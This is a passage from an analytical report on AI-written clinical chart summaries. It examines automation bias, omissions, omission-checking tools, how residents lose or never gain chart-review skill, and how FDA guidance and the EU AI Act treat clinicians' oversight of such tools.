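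When the AI makes a wrong suggestion, researchers can also check whether people repeat it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of breast imaging, counts an answer as automation bias only if it matches the AI's incorrect suggestion. This rule is sensible, although a weak reader might make the same mistake alone. It doesn't work for omissions, because a reader who misses a nodule the summary left out gives the same answer whether she trusted the summary or didn't know where to look. To find out which, researchers would have to test her on the chart without the summary.

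### Physicians trained to use AI

Teaching doctors about AI's errors might be an easier remedy than maintaining their chart-reading skill. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a trial in Pakistan of physicians with this kind of training. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half, chosen at random, got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

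*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians given flawed advice also made the correct first-choice diagnosis in fewer cases (76.1% versus 90.5%). Since their advice contained errors in only half the cases, the difference in those cases was probably about twice as large.

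Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was better at diagnosis. But the study compared flawed advice with good advice, and no group worked without AI. Some physicians may have scored lower with flawed advice because they lacked the skill to solve the case without help. Others may have had the skill but deferred to the AI. A simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, gives some support to the second explanation, because wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy below baseline.

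The trial also can't show that the course was useless because, as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained physicians for comparison. It does show that physicians who know AI makes mistakes can still miss a particular one. The same is probably true of charts. A course can teach a doctor that summaries omit things, but to find the nodule she still has to think to check the radiology report.

### Why fewer reported errors can be bad news

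Hospitals often monitor AI tools by asking users to report mistakes. If clinicians report every error they catch, the number of reports equals errors × r × s, so it falls both when summaries improve and when readers get worse. In the invented example below, either change halves the number of reports.

| Situation | Errors | r | s | Reported | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 30 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 12 | 18 |
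| Later, with better summaries | 15 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 9 |
| Later, with less skilled readers | 30 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 6 | 24 |

A manager who saw only the reports would reach the same conclusion in both cases, although missed errors fell by half in one and rose by a third in the other. She might relax the rules on checking, which would lower r and reduce the number of reports further.

The mix of reported errors can also mislead. In the earlier table, both clinicians check the same kind of summaries, but the skilled clinician reports more omissions than false statements, while her less skilled colleague reports twice as many false statements as omissions. As clinicians lost skill, omissions would be the first errors to disappear from their reports.

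A hospital needs an estimate of errors in AI summaries that does not depend on the clinicians who use them. It could, for example, have reviewers read a random sample of records in full, but those reviewers must be good at chart review.

### Whether checking is easier than reading from scratch

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Solving a crossword, for example, takes much longer than checking a finished one. A summary gives a clinician the main diagnoses and the order of events, so she might need far less skill to check it than to make sense of the chart alone.

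Clinicians can check most false statements in a summary without reading the whole record, especially when links to the source work well. Omissions are harder to check. Sánchez suggests that AI helps in mammography and colonoscopy partly because a clinician can easily check a flagged spot by looking at it. When AI produces a diagnosis in fluent prose, he argues, checking it takes much the same reasoning as making one independently. He presents this as a hypothesis, but it fits summaries too. To be sure that a summary leaves out nothing important, a clinician would have to read the whole record, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

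Checking a summary for omissions against the chart can be too expensive even for researchers. Lin and colleagues did not measure what share of omissions their tool finds, because clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences for each hospital stay. A patient's full history is longer still.

A realistic check of a summary means opening the two or three documents most likely to contain something it left out. This is faster than reviewing the chart from scratch, but choosing those documents is one of the harder parts of chart review.

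Reading the summary first may also make the check less independent. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. A doctor who has read a tidy account of a pneumonia has less reason to wonder what else the scan showed.

### Letting software look for omissions

Another program could do some of this checking. OmitEHR, which Lin and colleagues built at Stanford, checks AI-written hospital courses for omissions. It learned what matters from 5,000 hospital stays for which clinicians had written the hospital course, mostly before language models were in wide use. A language model labelled each of the 2.9 million sentences in the notes by whether the clinician's version included its content, and a smaller model learned to predict those labels.

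For a new patient, the smaller model ranks every sentence in the notes by how likely a clinician would be to include it. A language model then checks whether the AI summary covers the top 100 sentences, and the tool lists any that are missing. This takes under 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents.

Two clinicians reviewed the ten sentences that OmitEHR ranked highest as possible omissions from each of 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model. At least one clinician judged 141 of the 250 sentences to be clinically meaningful omissions, and both agreed on 71. When a general-purpose language model ranked the sentences instead, the figures were 83 and 17. OmitEHR found at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed in 24 of the 25 summaries.

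This is a promising way to make omissions easier to check, because it gives the clinician a specific sentence to consider. She still has to decide whether that sentence matters. The two reviewers disagreed about 70 of the 250 candidates, and both rejected another 109. Automated checks for false statements also produce false alarms, as Gao and colleagues found with Scout, and a clinician has to read the record to dismiss them.

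We don't know how many omissions OmitEHR misses. On test data, the 100 sentences it ranked highest included only 52% of those labelled as belonging in the summary. Many facts appear in more than one sentence, so the share of facts it overlooks may be below 48%. The reviewers also saw an AI-written explanation beside each candidate, and the test included no decoys to check whether they agreed too readily.

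A hospital could benefit from such a tool even if its clinicians became less careful. Suppose the tool removes half of the 30 errors in the earlier example, and the skilled clinician responds by opening a fifth of the records instead of half. She then catches 2.4 of the remaining 15 errors, and 12.6 get through, compared with 18 before.

But the remaining errors would probably be harder to find. OmitEHR compares the summary with sentences in the notes from one hospital stay. It might flag a note that mentions the nodule, but it can't flag the repeat scan that nobody ordered, because no sentence describes it. It would also miss a letter from another hospital if the letter wasn't among those notes.

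The model learns what matters from what clinicians write, including their bad habits. If they usually left nodules out of the hospital course, the model would learn to rank nodules low. Retraining it on newer documents could make this worse, because many of those will be lightly edited AI drafts. To keep the tool up to date as treatments change, a hospital would need some clinicians who still write the hospital course from the primary record.

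## What residents learn from chart work and what summaries take over

Doctors get most of their practice at chart review during residency, the years of supervised hospital work that follow medical school. On a teaching ward, residents do much of the reading and writing of charts under an attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patients. AI can now draft much of this work, so a new resident may see an AI draft before ever doing the task alone.

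### A resident's day in the chart

A hypothetical first-year resident reads her patients' charts at six in the morning, before rounds with the attending. One patient has fluid in his lungs from heart failure and is on his third day of furosemide, which makes him pass the extra fluid as urine. His creatinine, a blood test that rises when the kidneys are working poorly, has gone from 1.1 to 1.4 to 1.8. The drug may have removed too much fluid, in which case she should pause it. Or he may still have so much fluid that his kidneys can't work properly, in which case he needs more of the drug. She finds in the chart that he has lost four kilograms and that a nurse recorded dizziness when he stood up. Both suggest too much fluid loss, so she plans to recommend a pause. An hour later, the attending tells her whether she is right.

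An AI draft could put the creatinine, the weight and the nurse's remark side by side. The resident would then get no practice at finding them but would still have to explain them. If the draft added "likely excess fluid loss, consider holding furosemide", she would only have to agree or disagree.

In the afternoon the resident admits a woman with chest pain. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) cites a study of more than 42 million US emergency visits for chest pain. In that study, 5.1% of visits ended in a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a closely related emergency), and more than half had a cause outside the heart. The resident therefore has to keep several explanations in mind while she questions the patient and searches the record. She finds three earlier visits, all attributed to acid reflux. If she opens the latest one, she will see that the patient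 went home before the second of two blood tests for heart damage, so nobody ruled out a heart problem that day. A summary might include only "three previous visits for reflux", and a resident who read that first would probably ask more about heartburn than about pain when climbing stairs.

When a resident hands her patients over to the night doctor in the evening, she has to predict what could go wrong. A man with heart failure may become breathless again without furosemide, so she writes down what to do if he does. The next morning she learns whether she predicted well. An AI draft of the handover can list his diagnoses, drugs and results and leave the prediction to her, or it can include the instructions too.

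When the patient goes home, the resident writes the discharge summary. She has to decide which drug changes are permanent, what remains unresolved and who will deal with it. Going back through the stay also shows her how her early guesses turned out. With an AI draft, she starts with information she didn't select. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) describes a first-year resident who has AI write the discharge summary, reviews it without scrutiny and submits it. The residents in NYU's editing experiment also left most of the AI's text unchanged.

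### Two doctors and one summary

An attending with a full ward can't read every chart in detail, so she depends on the resident's account, asks questions and looks up a few things herself. This gives the patient two layers of checking, provided that at least one of the doctors has read the record. If the resident prepares from an AI summary and the attending glances at the same summary, both doctors are relying on a text that nobody has checked against the record.

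A rough calculation shows when this matters. Suppose a resident who reads the record finds 70% of the important facts, and an attending who skims it finds 50%. Suppose also that a doctor who uses the summary learns everything in it and nothing else. If each reader misses facts independently of the others, the number of important facts that neither doctor learns is as follows.

| Resident reads | Attending reads | Missed per 1,000 if the summary omits 5% | Missed per 1,000 if it omits 20% |
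|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Record | 150 | 150 |
| Summary | Summary | 50 | 200 |
| Summary | Record | 25 | 100 |
| Record | Summary | 15 | 60 |

With these invented numbers, two doctors who share a summary miss fewer facts than two hurried readers of the record if the summary is good, and more if it is poor. In both columns, the team does best when the resident reads the record and the attending reads the summary, which also gives the resident practice reading charts. The real advantage would be smaller because the software and the resident tend to miss the same facts. For example, a tired resident is likely to skip a faxed letter that the software can't read.

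An attending may not be able to tell from a presentation whether the resident has worked through the chart. A clear, well-ordered presentation used to be fairly good evidence of this, but a resident can now give one after reading a summary. Tsim and colleagues cite an account of a second-year resident whose AI-generated note was "flawless" in structure and detail, but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. The attending discovered this only by asking. In *Deskilling dilemma*, an opinion article, El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026) add that trainees often know more about the technology than the people who teach them, so some attendings supervise the use of tools they don't fully understand.

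### The never-skilling argument

凤凰网's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a 2026 *Guardian* piece by Simar Bajaj, a medical student and journalist at Stanford, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon at Johns Hopkins. They argue that when a teacher asked for a list of possible diagnoses, a trainee used to struggle, give an incomplete list and learn from what was missing, sometimes with embarrassment. Now the trainee can get a nearly perfect list from OpenEvidence, an AI chatbot for clinicians, without the struggle. BMJ similarly warns that learners who skip the first attempt move "from creating to comparing".

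Ke and colleagues published an academic version of the never-skilling argument in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Cottingham (2026) interviewed Nan Liu for *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*. Liu's team proposes that never-skilling happens in three ways: AI supplies the answers, so trainees don't develop clinical reasoning; they don't learn when to trust the output and when to check it; and they stop monitoring their own reasoning, so they don't notice when they are unsure.

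These writers are mostly concerned with diagnosis. Applied to charts, their argument has three steps:

1. Residents learn chart review by working through charts themselves.
2. A resident who sees a summary first does less of that work, and checking the summary doesn't replace it.
3. A resident who misses this practice will not make it up later.

The Oregon simulations provide decent evidence for the first step, although some of the improvement after feedback probably came from familiarity with the test.

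Some evidence from before AI supports the claim that seeing the answer first reduces learning. In 2011 the body that accredits US residency programmes tightened its limits on working hours, and doctors on night shifts took over more of the admissions. First-year residents then inherited patients whom someone else had already assessed. *A qualitative assessment of internal medicine resident perceptions of graduate medical education* quotes one of them: "The thinking process is basically taken out of the equation." All the residents in the study worried that first-year residents were getting too little clinical experience. Inheriting a night doctor's assessment closely resembles starting from an AI draft, except that the night doctor was a colleague who could explain it. The study also recorded only what residents felt and did not test their skill.

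Shen and Tamkin's experiment supports the same step, since programmers who had AI learned less on average than those without it, although some learned as much. In an experiment that Tsim and colleagues cite, misleading AI explanations pushed medical students' diagnostic accuracy below that of students who had no explanation, and the students' confidence no longer matched how often they were right. This was an immediate effect of bad advice, so it doesn't show that their judgement would stay worse. Trainees also misjudge their own performance without AI. In a 2019 study of 157 first-year medical students, at least 95% overestimated how well they had done with simulated patients.

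Experience seems to change how people use an AI's explanation. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes research in which clinicians compared the explanation with a diagnosis they already had in mind, while non-experts used it to form an opinion. The people who deferred most to the AI also performed worst without it. A new resident is somewhere between these two groups. If she forms her view of the patient from the summary, she has no independent view to compare it with.

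According to Greengrass, Ke and colleagues draw on the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners can become redundant or even disruptive as they learn more. On its own, this effect suggests that residents should get summaries early and lose them later. It supports starting without summaries and adding them later only if a summary differs from the guidance in that research. It probably does, because beginners in those studies typically learn from worked examples, which show every step of a solution, while a summary gives the result and leaves out the search. A tool that explained "the clinic note says held, but I looked for cardiology's reply and found it among the scans" would be much closer to a worked example.

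The weakest step is the claim that residents can't catch up. Bajaj and Sakran write that doctors who forget how to reason may relearn it, but that those who never learned may be unable to. They could be right, but nobody seems to have tested this for chart review, and in the simple practice model a beginner catches up with an expert if both get the same practice for long enough. The obstacle is more likely to be practical, because a doctor who finishes residency loses her best source of feedback, an attending who questions her every morning about what she found in the chart. Greengrass also points out that expertise is uneven, and an experienced doctor may have no illness script for an unfamiliar problem. A senior surgeon who relies on summaries of psychiatric notes might never learn to read the notes either.

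### What teachers, trainees and surveys report

Doctors who teach often worry about how AI affects trainees. In *AI made me a better doctor* (The Straits Times, 2026), the physician Rachael Bedard writes that she uses AI in her practice all the time and that it improves her work. She is confident that she has mastered what doctors do, but worries about students and residents who are still learning it. In AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, Fares Alahdab of the University of Missouri says that his students begin to off-load their thinking before they realise it. Some students share this worry. One wrote in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that relying on AI in the clinic might get in the way of learning, and described asking ChatGPT which questions an attending was likely to ask on rounds.

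*Resident physicians are using health AI tools. Now what?* (Garvey, 2025) includes a more reassuring account from Kimberly Lomis, who leads work on medical education at the American Medical Association (AMA). She says very few of the residents she talks to use AI to get a quick answer, and most use it for administrative tasks or to test their ideas. Residents may describe their habits more favourably to an AMA official than to each other. "Administrative" is also ambiguous, because many people would apply it to discharge summaries and pre-visit reading, the work that may teach chart review.

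All of this evidence, including the surveys, is opinion and personal experience. The widely repeated figure that 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses fear a loss of skill comes from Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*. Ipsos surveyed 355 clinicians and 254 patients for that report in mid-March, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients* (2026). Wolters Kluwer benefits from this concern because it sells UpToDate, a medical reference that its report names as one of the trusted databases clinicians use to check AI output.

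The survey asked about over-reliance on AI in general, so the 77% who were worried may not have been thinking of chart summaries. The gap between physicians and nurses could easily be due to chance in a sample this size. Among patients, 68% were also worried. Few of them could have seen a doctor's skill decline, which suggests that the question measured a general unease about AI.

A larger AMA survey in 2026, which had nearly 1,700 respondents according to mHealthSpot's *Physician use of AI doubles to 81%*, asked about trainees directly. EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* reports that 70% of physicians were very or somewhat concerned about skill loss among today's medical students and residents. This is better evidence of what the profession believes, but it doesn't show whether any residents have become worse at reading charts.

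### Chart work that teaches little

Much of what residents do in the record is clerical. They retype laboratory results, request documents from other hospitals and scroll past copied text. They learn very little from rereading an old plan that has been copied into note after note. UCSF's *Precision Summarization* (2025), a proposal for a summary tool, estimates that specialists spend 15 to 45 minutes per patient on chart review and 6 to 12 hours a week on the resulting overhead. People proposing such a tool have a reason to choose high figures, but any doctor who has searched through scanned faxes would recognise the complaint.

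Lomis argues that if AI took over tasks that teach nothing, residents would have more time for other activities, including rest. A resident with an extra half hour could examine the man with heart failure again, or ask the attending why his kidneys got worse. She might learn more medicine from either than from scrolling through his chart. But the hospital could instead give her more patients, and no trial seems to have measured what residents do with the time they save.

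Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, says in AAMC's article that he can no longer read a map and doesn't mind. He thinks rejecting AI would mean keeping a health system that already fails patients and burns out doctors. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), surgeon Nabil Chehade says he once worried that young surgeons trained on keyhole and robotic operations didn't know how to open an abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he says, the technology can handle many of those complications without open surgery.

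*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), an editorial in *npj Digital Medicine*, casts doubt on the comparison between AI and school calculators, because AI increasingly takes over judgement and interpretation as well as routine work. Calculators caused a similar alarm, which the editorial describes as unfounded. Schools protected the core skills and moved the emphasis to harder reasoning.

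So the dispute is largely about which parts of chart work are routine, and that is hard to decide. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* describes handing over "low-level data extraction and synthesis" as a benefit because it frees doctors to concentrate on complex decisions. It also warns that trainees may never form good mental models if AI spares them the effort of "independent diagnostic synthesis". In the chart of the man with heart failure, these are nearly the same activity, because the resident who puts his weight next to his creatinine is extracting data and also doing part of the diagnosis.

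Lomis suggests asking whether each task that AI removes had educational value and, if so, whether trainees could get that value another way. By this test, residents can stop retyping laboratory results, provided they still look at them. Choosing which old notes to open is harder to give up, since it's unclear where else they would learn that skill.

### The trials leave trainees out

No published study seems to have compared residents' ability to piece together a chart after training with and without AI summaries. The colonoscopy studies provide the closest evidence on medical trainees. A review, Natali (2025), also found a lack of systematic evidence on how, when and for whom AI causes deskilling in healthcare.

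UCLA's randomised trial of Epic's summaries can't show how they affect residents' chart-review skill, because residents are excluded. UCLA's listing excludes "trainee providers (e.g., residents, medical students)", and Syfrah's copy of the official registry record, NCT07438743, has the same exclusion. Even with residents, the trial would provide little evidence about skill, because it doesn't test clinicians on a chart without the tool. Its main outcome is clinicians' own rating, after 90 days, of how demanding it is to prepare for a visit. Other outcomes include time in the chart and how effective clinicians think their preparation is.

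UCLA still plans to use the results to guide the rollout to all providers in its health system. If that includes residents, it will be relying on evidence from clinicians who had already finished their training. A finding that summaries reduce workload might well apply to residents too, but it would not show whether they still learn to read a chart.

Other trials also leave out trainees. UCLA's earlier trial of AI scribes, software that drafts a note from the conversation with a patient, excluded trainees and attendings who work only with trainees, according to Veeva's *A randomized controlled trial of ambient artificial intelligence scribe technologies*. A University of Pennsylvania trial of AI-written handoffs is for attending physicians, according to FindATrial's *Intelligent LLM-assisted structured handoffs for inpatient hospitalists*, even though residents write many of the handoffs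 in a teaching hospital. Stanford tested its discharge summaries on a unit without trainees. There may be good reasons for these choices, such as protecting trainees from an unproven tool or avoiding the complication of residents changing wards every few weeks. But as a result, hospitals know less about how these tools affect trainees than about how they affect attendings, even though trainees have the most to learn.

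Some studies compare work with and without AI on the same kind of task. Veeva's *LLM assisted vs manual writing for clinical documentation* lists a trial in which clinicians write discharge documents for six simulated cases, either by hand or with an AI draft. The investigators measure time and quality. With little extra work, a similar study could recruit residents and have them work through one unfamiliar chart without AI at the end.

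### Rules on when residents get the tools

Several groups want residents to show that they can do a task before AI does it for them. After a pilot in the internal medicine residency at Johns Hopkins, Abernethy and colleagues recommended that residents show basic competence in writing notes before they use AI scribes. Chen and colleagues, who cite that work, propose that supervisors decide when each learner is ready, based on notes they have watched the learner write. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests restricting AI tools in clinical care until trainees have basic clinical competence. Bruce Levy, who directs a fellowship at Geisinger, asks about the same restriction in Garvey's article.

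These are recommendations, and no residency programme appears to have published a rule that delays or restricts residents' use of chart summaries. In a survey that Tsim and colleagues cite, 85.5% of doctors in postgraduate training already used AI tools, while 97.1% had received no formal instruction in AI.

Educators also disagree about when to introduce AI. Liu told Cottingham that students should first reason independently, then practise finding AI's errors, and only later work with AI on real problems. Laurah Turner's college at the University of Cincinnati uses AI exercises from the first year of medical school, but her exercises are designed to make students think, so her position is closer to Liu's than it sounds. Tsim and colleagues object to any rule that treats a whole year group alike, because a resident may be ready to delegate one task but not another. They would decide task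 by task, which is more precise but requires residents to judge their own ability, something trainees do badly.

A rule about scribes would not cover summaries. A resident can write an excellent note about the patient in front of her and still miss a cardiologist's letter in the chart, so a programme would have to test her on reading old records before giving her a tool that summarises them. Until then, it would also need to turn off summaries that appear automatically when she opens a chart.

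Withholding the tool can also harm patients. On a busy night, a first-year resident without summaries may miss a fact she would have seen in one, and the attending who could catch the mistake may be asleep. A programme could limit this risk by having residents read the record unaided on quieter shifts, or by letting them open the summary after they have written their own account of the patient.

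## Whether the skill still matters for oversight

Having residents read charts unaided takes time, so it is worth doing only if doctors will still need the skill when those residents are senior. Some doctors suspect they won't need it by then.

### Skills that medicine no longer needs

In *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, a news article about the fall in detection at the Polish colonoscopy centres, Rosenbluth reports that Robert Wachter first asked whether the decline matters. Wachter pointed out that many doctors today would struggle to examine a heart or lungs without a stethoscope, which doctors did in the eighteenth century. Nabil Chehade's young surgeons, who never learned to open an abdomen, are a more recent example.

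In *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) expect AI to take over routine tasks and doctors to move on to harder reasoning, talking with patients and supervising the AI. They think deskilling becomes a legitimate concern only when a machine does a whole task by itself, which they believe is still far off in medicine.

Doctors probably need chart-review skill most while software does much of the work but still makes mistakes that they have to catch. If software could do the whole task reliably, nobody would need the skill. Oettl and colleagues accept that validating AI will take deep medical knowledge, and they consider never-skilling a greater long-term threat than deskilling.

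Failures are also easier to notice in the historical examples than in summaries. A doctor can tell that her stethoscope is broken because she hears nothing, even if she never learned to listen with her ear against the patient's chest. A summary that leaves out a cardiologist's letter looks as complete as any other, so she would have to check the chart to notice the omission.

Chehade's example is closer to chart review, because open surgery was the fallback when keyhole surgery went wrong. Technology eventually replaced much of that fallback too, but he told Tanner that people have to work towards such solutions. Software could also replace much of chart review as a fallback if it becomes good at finding omissions.

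### Why someone has to keep checking

Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist in London, told Rosenbluth that AI differs from earlier tools because it needs long-term human oversight. Developers train a model at one point in time, and its performance can get worse as the world changes. Even new ceiling lights can make some tools' results completely wrong. Ahmad asks how he will detect the errors if he loses his skills.

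A change in paperwork could affect a chart summary. If a hospital's cardiologists started recording decisions about blood thinners in a new type of document that the summary tool doesn't receive, all later summaries would omit those decisions but read as well as before. A supplier might also switch to a newer model that is better on average but worse at putting events in order.

Ahmad's argument shows that some people must be able to check the tool, but not that every doctor must. Suppose a hospital produces 500 summaries a day, 1 in 200 has a serious error, and a small team compares 10 a day with the full record. The team will find an error about every 20 days. If the change in paperwork raises the error rate to 1 in 20, the team will find one about every 2 days and should soon notice that something is wrong.

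But the team does little for individual patients. At the original rate, about 50 summaries with serious errors reach doctors in the 20 days the team takes to find one. Only the doctors treating those patients could catch the rest, so the number of doctors who need chart-review skill depends on how many scattered errors remain.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft, is the classic account of this problem. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to people. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so she needs more skill than average, but she has had less practice.

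Bainbridge argued that people can recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they develop it only through use and feedback. She thought the automated plants of her time relied on monitoring by people who had once run the process by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Hospitals are in a similar position now, because most of their doctors learned to read charts before AI summaries existed.

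She also doubted that people could monitor automation well even with the right skills. Research on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for rare events beyond about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A box that doctors tick to confirm they have checked a summary would have the same weakness.

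A company often installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge wrote that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task", because the monitor can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. A doctor who has two minutes to check a summary of 300 notes is in much the same position. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but a missing fact is hard to notice in a fluent summary.

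Asking for more checking can also make performance worse. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators did worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. A hospital that told doctors to verify every summary in full might get a similar result.

Strauch, in a later review also called *Ironies of Automation*, credits Bainbridge with predicting problems that have since led to accidents, and considers them unresolved. But Bainbridge's argument fits chart review imperfectly. A doctor isn't watching a dial for hours, and she can still look things up in the record later. Errors in today's summaries also seem common enough that a doctor who checks will find some, which gives her a reason to keep checking.

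As summaries improve, doctors will find fewer omissions to motivate them to keep checking the chart. A doctor who finds a serious omission in one summary in 20 will probably keep looking, but at one in 2,000 she may go months without finding any. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

### When losing the skill would be safe

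Hospitals could let chart-review skill fade without much risk to patients if four conditions held.

| Condition | Does it hold for chart summaries today? |
|---|---|
| The hospital knows how often summaries are wrong, including omissions, and the rate is low | No |
| An independent check catches the errors that remain | No, though research tools are promising |
| Clinicians have the tool wherever and whenever they work | No |
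| Enough people can still audit the tool | Probably |

Published error rates vary widely and mostly describe older models, so a hospital can't use them to predict how a current model will perform on its own charts. The hospital would also need to know how many of the errors are serious.

OmitEHR is the most promising tool so far for an independent check, but nobody knows what share of omissions it misses. Error reports from clinicians aren't independent, because clinicians also report fewer errors when they get worse at reviewing charts.

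Clinicians don't always have access to AI. Wachter told Rosenbluth that deskilling could be dangerous during the current transition even if the tools were perfect, because a doctor used to AI may move to an employer without it. Eric Poon, Duke Health's chief health information officer, said at the meeting Tanner covered that "everybody is uncomfortable" when the AI is unavailable. That discomfort doesn't show that care gets worse, though, and it is unclear how often summary tools go down. Skill at reading the record also won't help if the whole record system fails.

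A rough calculation suggests that short outages matter less than hidden faults. Suppose a skilled doctor working without AI misses 30% of the important facts in a chart, a summary omits 5%, and a doctor who has lost the skill misses 60% when she has to read alone. If she otherwise relies entirely on the summary, and the tool is down for a share *u* of the time, then:

**Average share of facts missed = 5% × (1 − u) + 60% × u**

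With the tool down 1% of the time, she misses about 5.6% on average. It would have to be down 45% of the time before she missed as much as the skilled doctor without AI. If she moves to a hospital without the tool, *u* is 1, and she misses twice as much as a skilled colleague.

Suppose the tool never goes down, but a change in paperwork raises its omissions from 5% to 35% for half the year. The doctor misses an average of 20% over the year, the same as if the tool had been down for more than three months. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases is realistic, because everyone notices an outage and the hospital would fix it quickly, while a hidden fault lasts until somebody compares the summaries with the record.

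This is why the fourth condition matters so much. It probably holds today, because most practising doctors trained without summaries. Even if no new doctor learns to read charts well, about 70% of today's skilled readers would still be working in ten years, assuming careers last about 35 years and doctors' ages are evenly spread. Some of them may be out of practice. A hospital could therefore go a long time without noticing a shortage, and by the time it did, it would have fewer people to teach the skill.

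### The FDA's independent-review criterion

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some decision support software, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The FDA issued this non-binding guidance on 6 January and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. Exempt software has to meet four criteria:

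1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a tracing of the heart's electrical activity.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or discharge summaries.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives her recommendations, without replacing her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

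The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the information the software uses, describing in plain language how they built and tested it, and showing the user when expected data are missing. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA adds that automation bias increases under time pressure.

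The criterion is about what the software makes possible, and the FDA largely assumes that users are able to do the review. Its examples of acceptable software describe a user who "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the guidelines or studies behind a recommendation. It says developers may sometimes need to test usability, but it doesn't ask hospitals to check whether their clinicians can still do the review. A summary tool that linked every statement to its source could arguably meet the criterion even if its users could no longer find what it had left out.

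Chart summaries may not have to meet the criterion. The FDA includes "patient data reports and summaries" among its examples of exempt functions. But the tools it describes under that heading do much less than summarise a whole chart. They suggest assessments before discharge or gather instructions for discharge papers.

The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA does not directly address generative AI and leaves the status of many documentation tools open. The agency has previously treated some documentation software as administrative support, which doesn't have to meet the four criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a set of slides by FDA officials Faruq and Deoras, lists a further exemption for electronic patient records. A supplier might argue that either exemption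 covers its summaries.

A single sentence in a tool's output could also determine whether the FDA regulates the tool as a device. A summary that lists the past visits of the drowsy woman on apixaban contains no recommendation. If the tool also analysed her record for signs of a stroke and alerted the doctor, it would resemble the stroke and sepsis alerts that the FDA regulates as devices. Summaries designed for emergency departments are harder to classify because, as Covington notes, the FDA hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical.

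### Oversight and competence in the EU AI Act

As adopted in 2024, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret their output correctly and override it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For chart summaries, that competence should include chart review, but the Act doesn't explicitly require it.

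Neither duty applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed most of the high-risk rules (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). These rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems with a listed high-risk use, such as screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

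A chart-summary tool doesn't obviously fit any of the high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act, so it would most likely count as high-risk because it is a medical device. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* describes this route, which covers AI that is a regulated product or part of one. Whether a summary tool is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. A company that sells the tool to save reading time has a better case that it isn't a medical device than one that promises help with diagnosis.

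The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) may eventually clarify such cases. The Commission was consulting on the draft until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* reports that emergency triage systems may count as medical devices under the draft. This gives little guidance on tools that only summarise records, because triage systems also rank patients by urgency.

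The duties may never apply to medical devices. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving the medical device laws to a different part of the Act, and Hogan Lovells expects that very few of the Act's provisions would then cover the devices. Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center says the Commission could later restore some of the requirements.

Hospitals that use AI also have a general duty to support their staff's AI literacy. Before the July amendment weakened this duty, hospitals had to ensure that their staff were AI literate. AI literacy training need not include practice at reading charts.

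### Who doctors think is responsible

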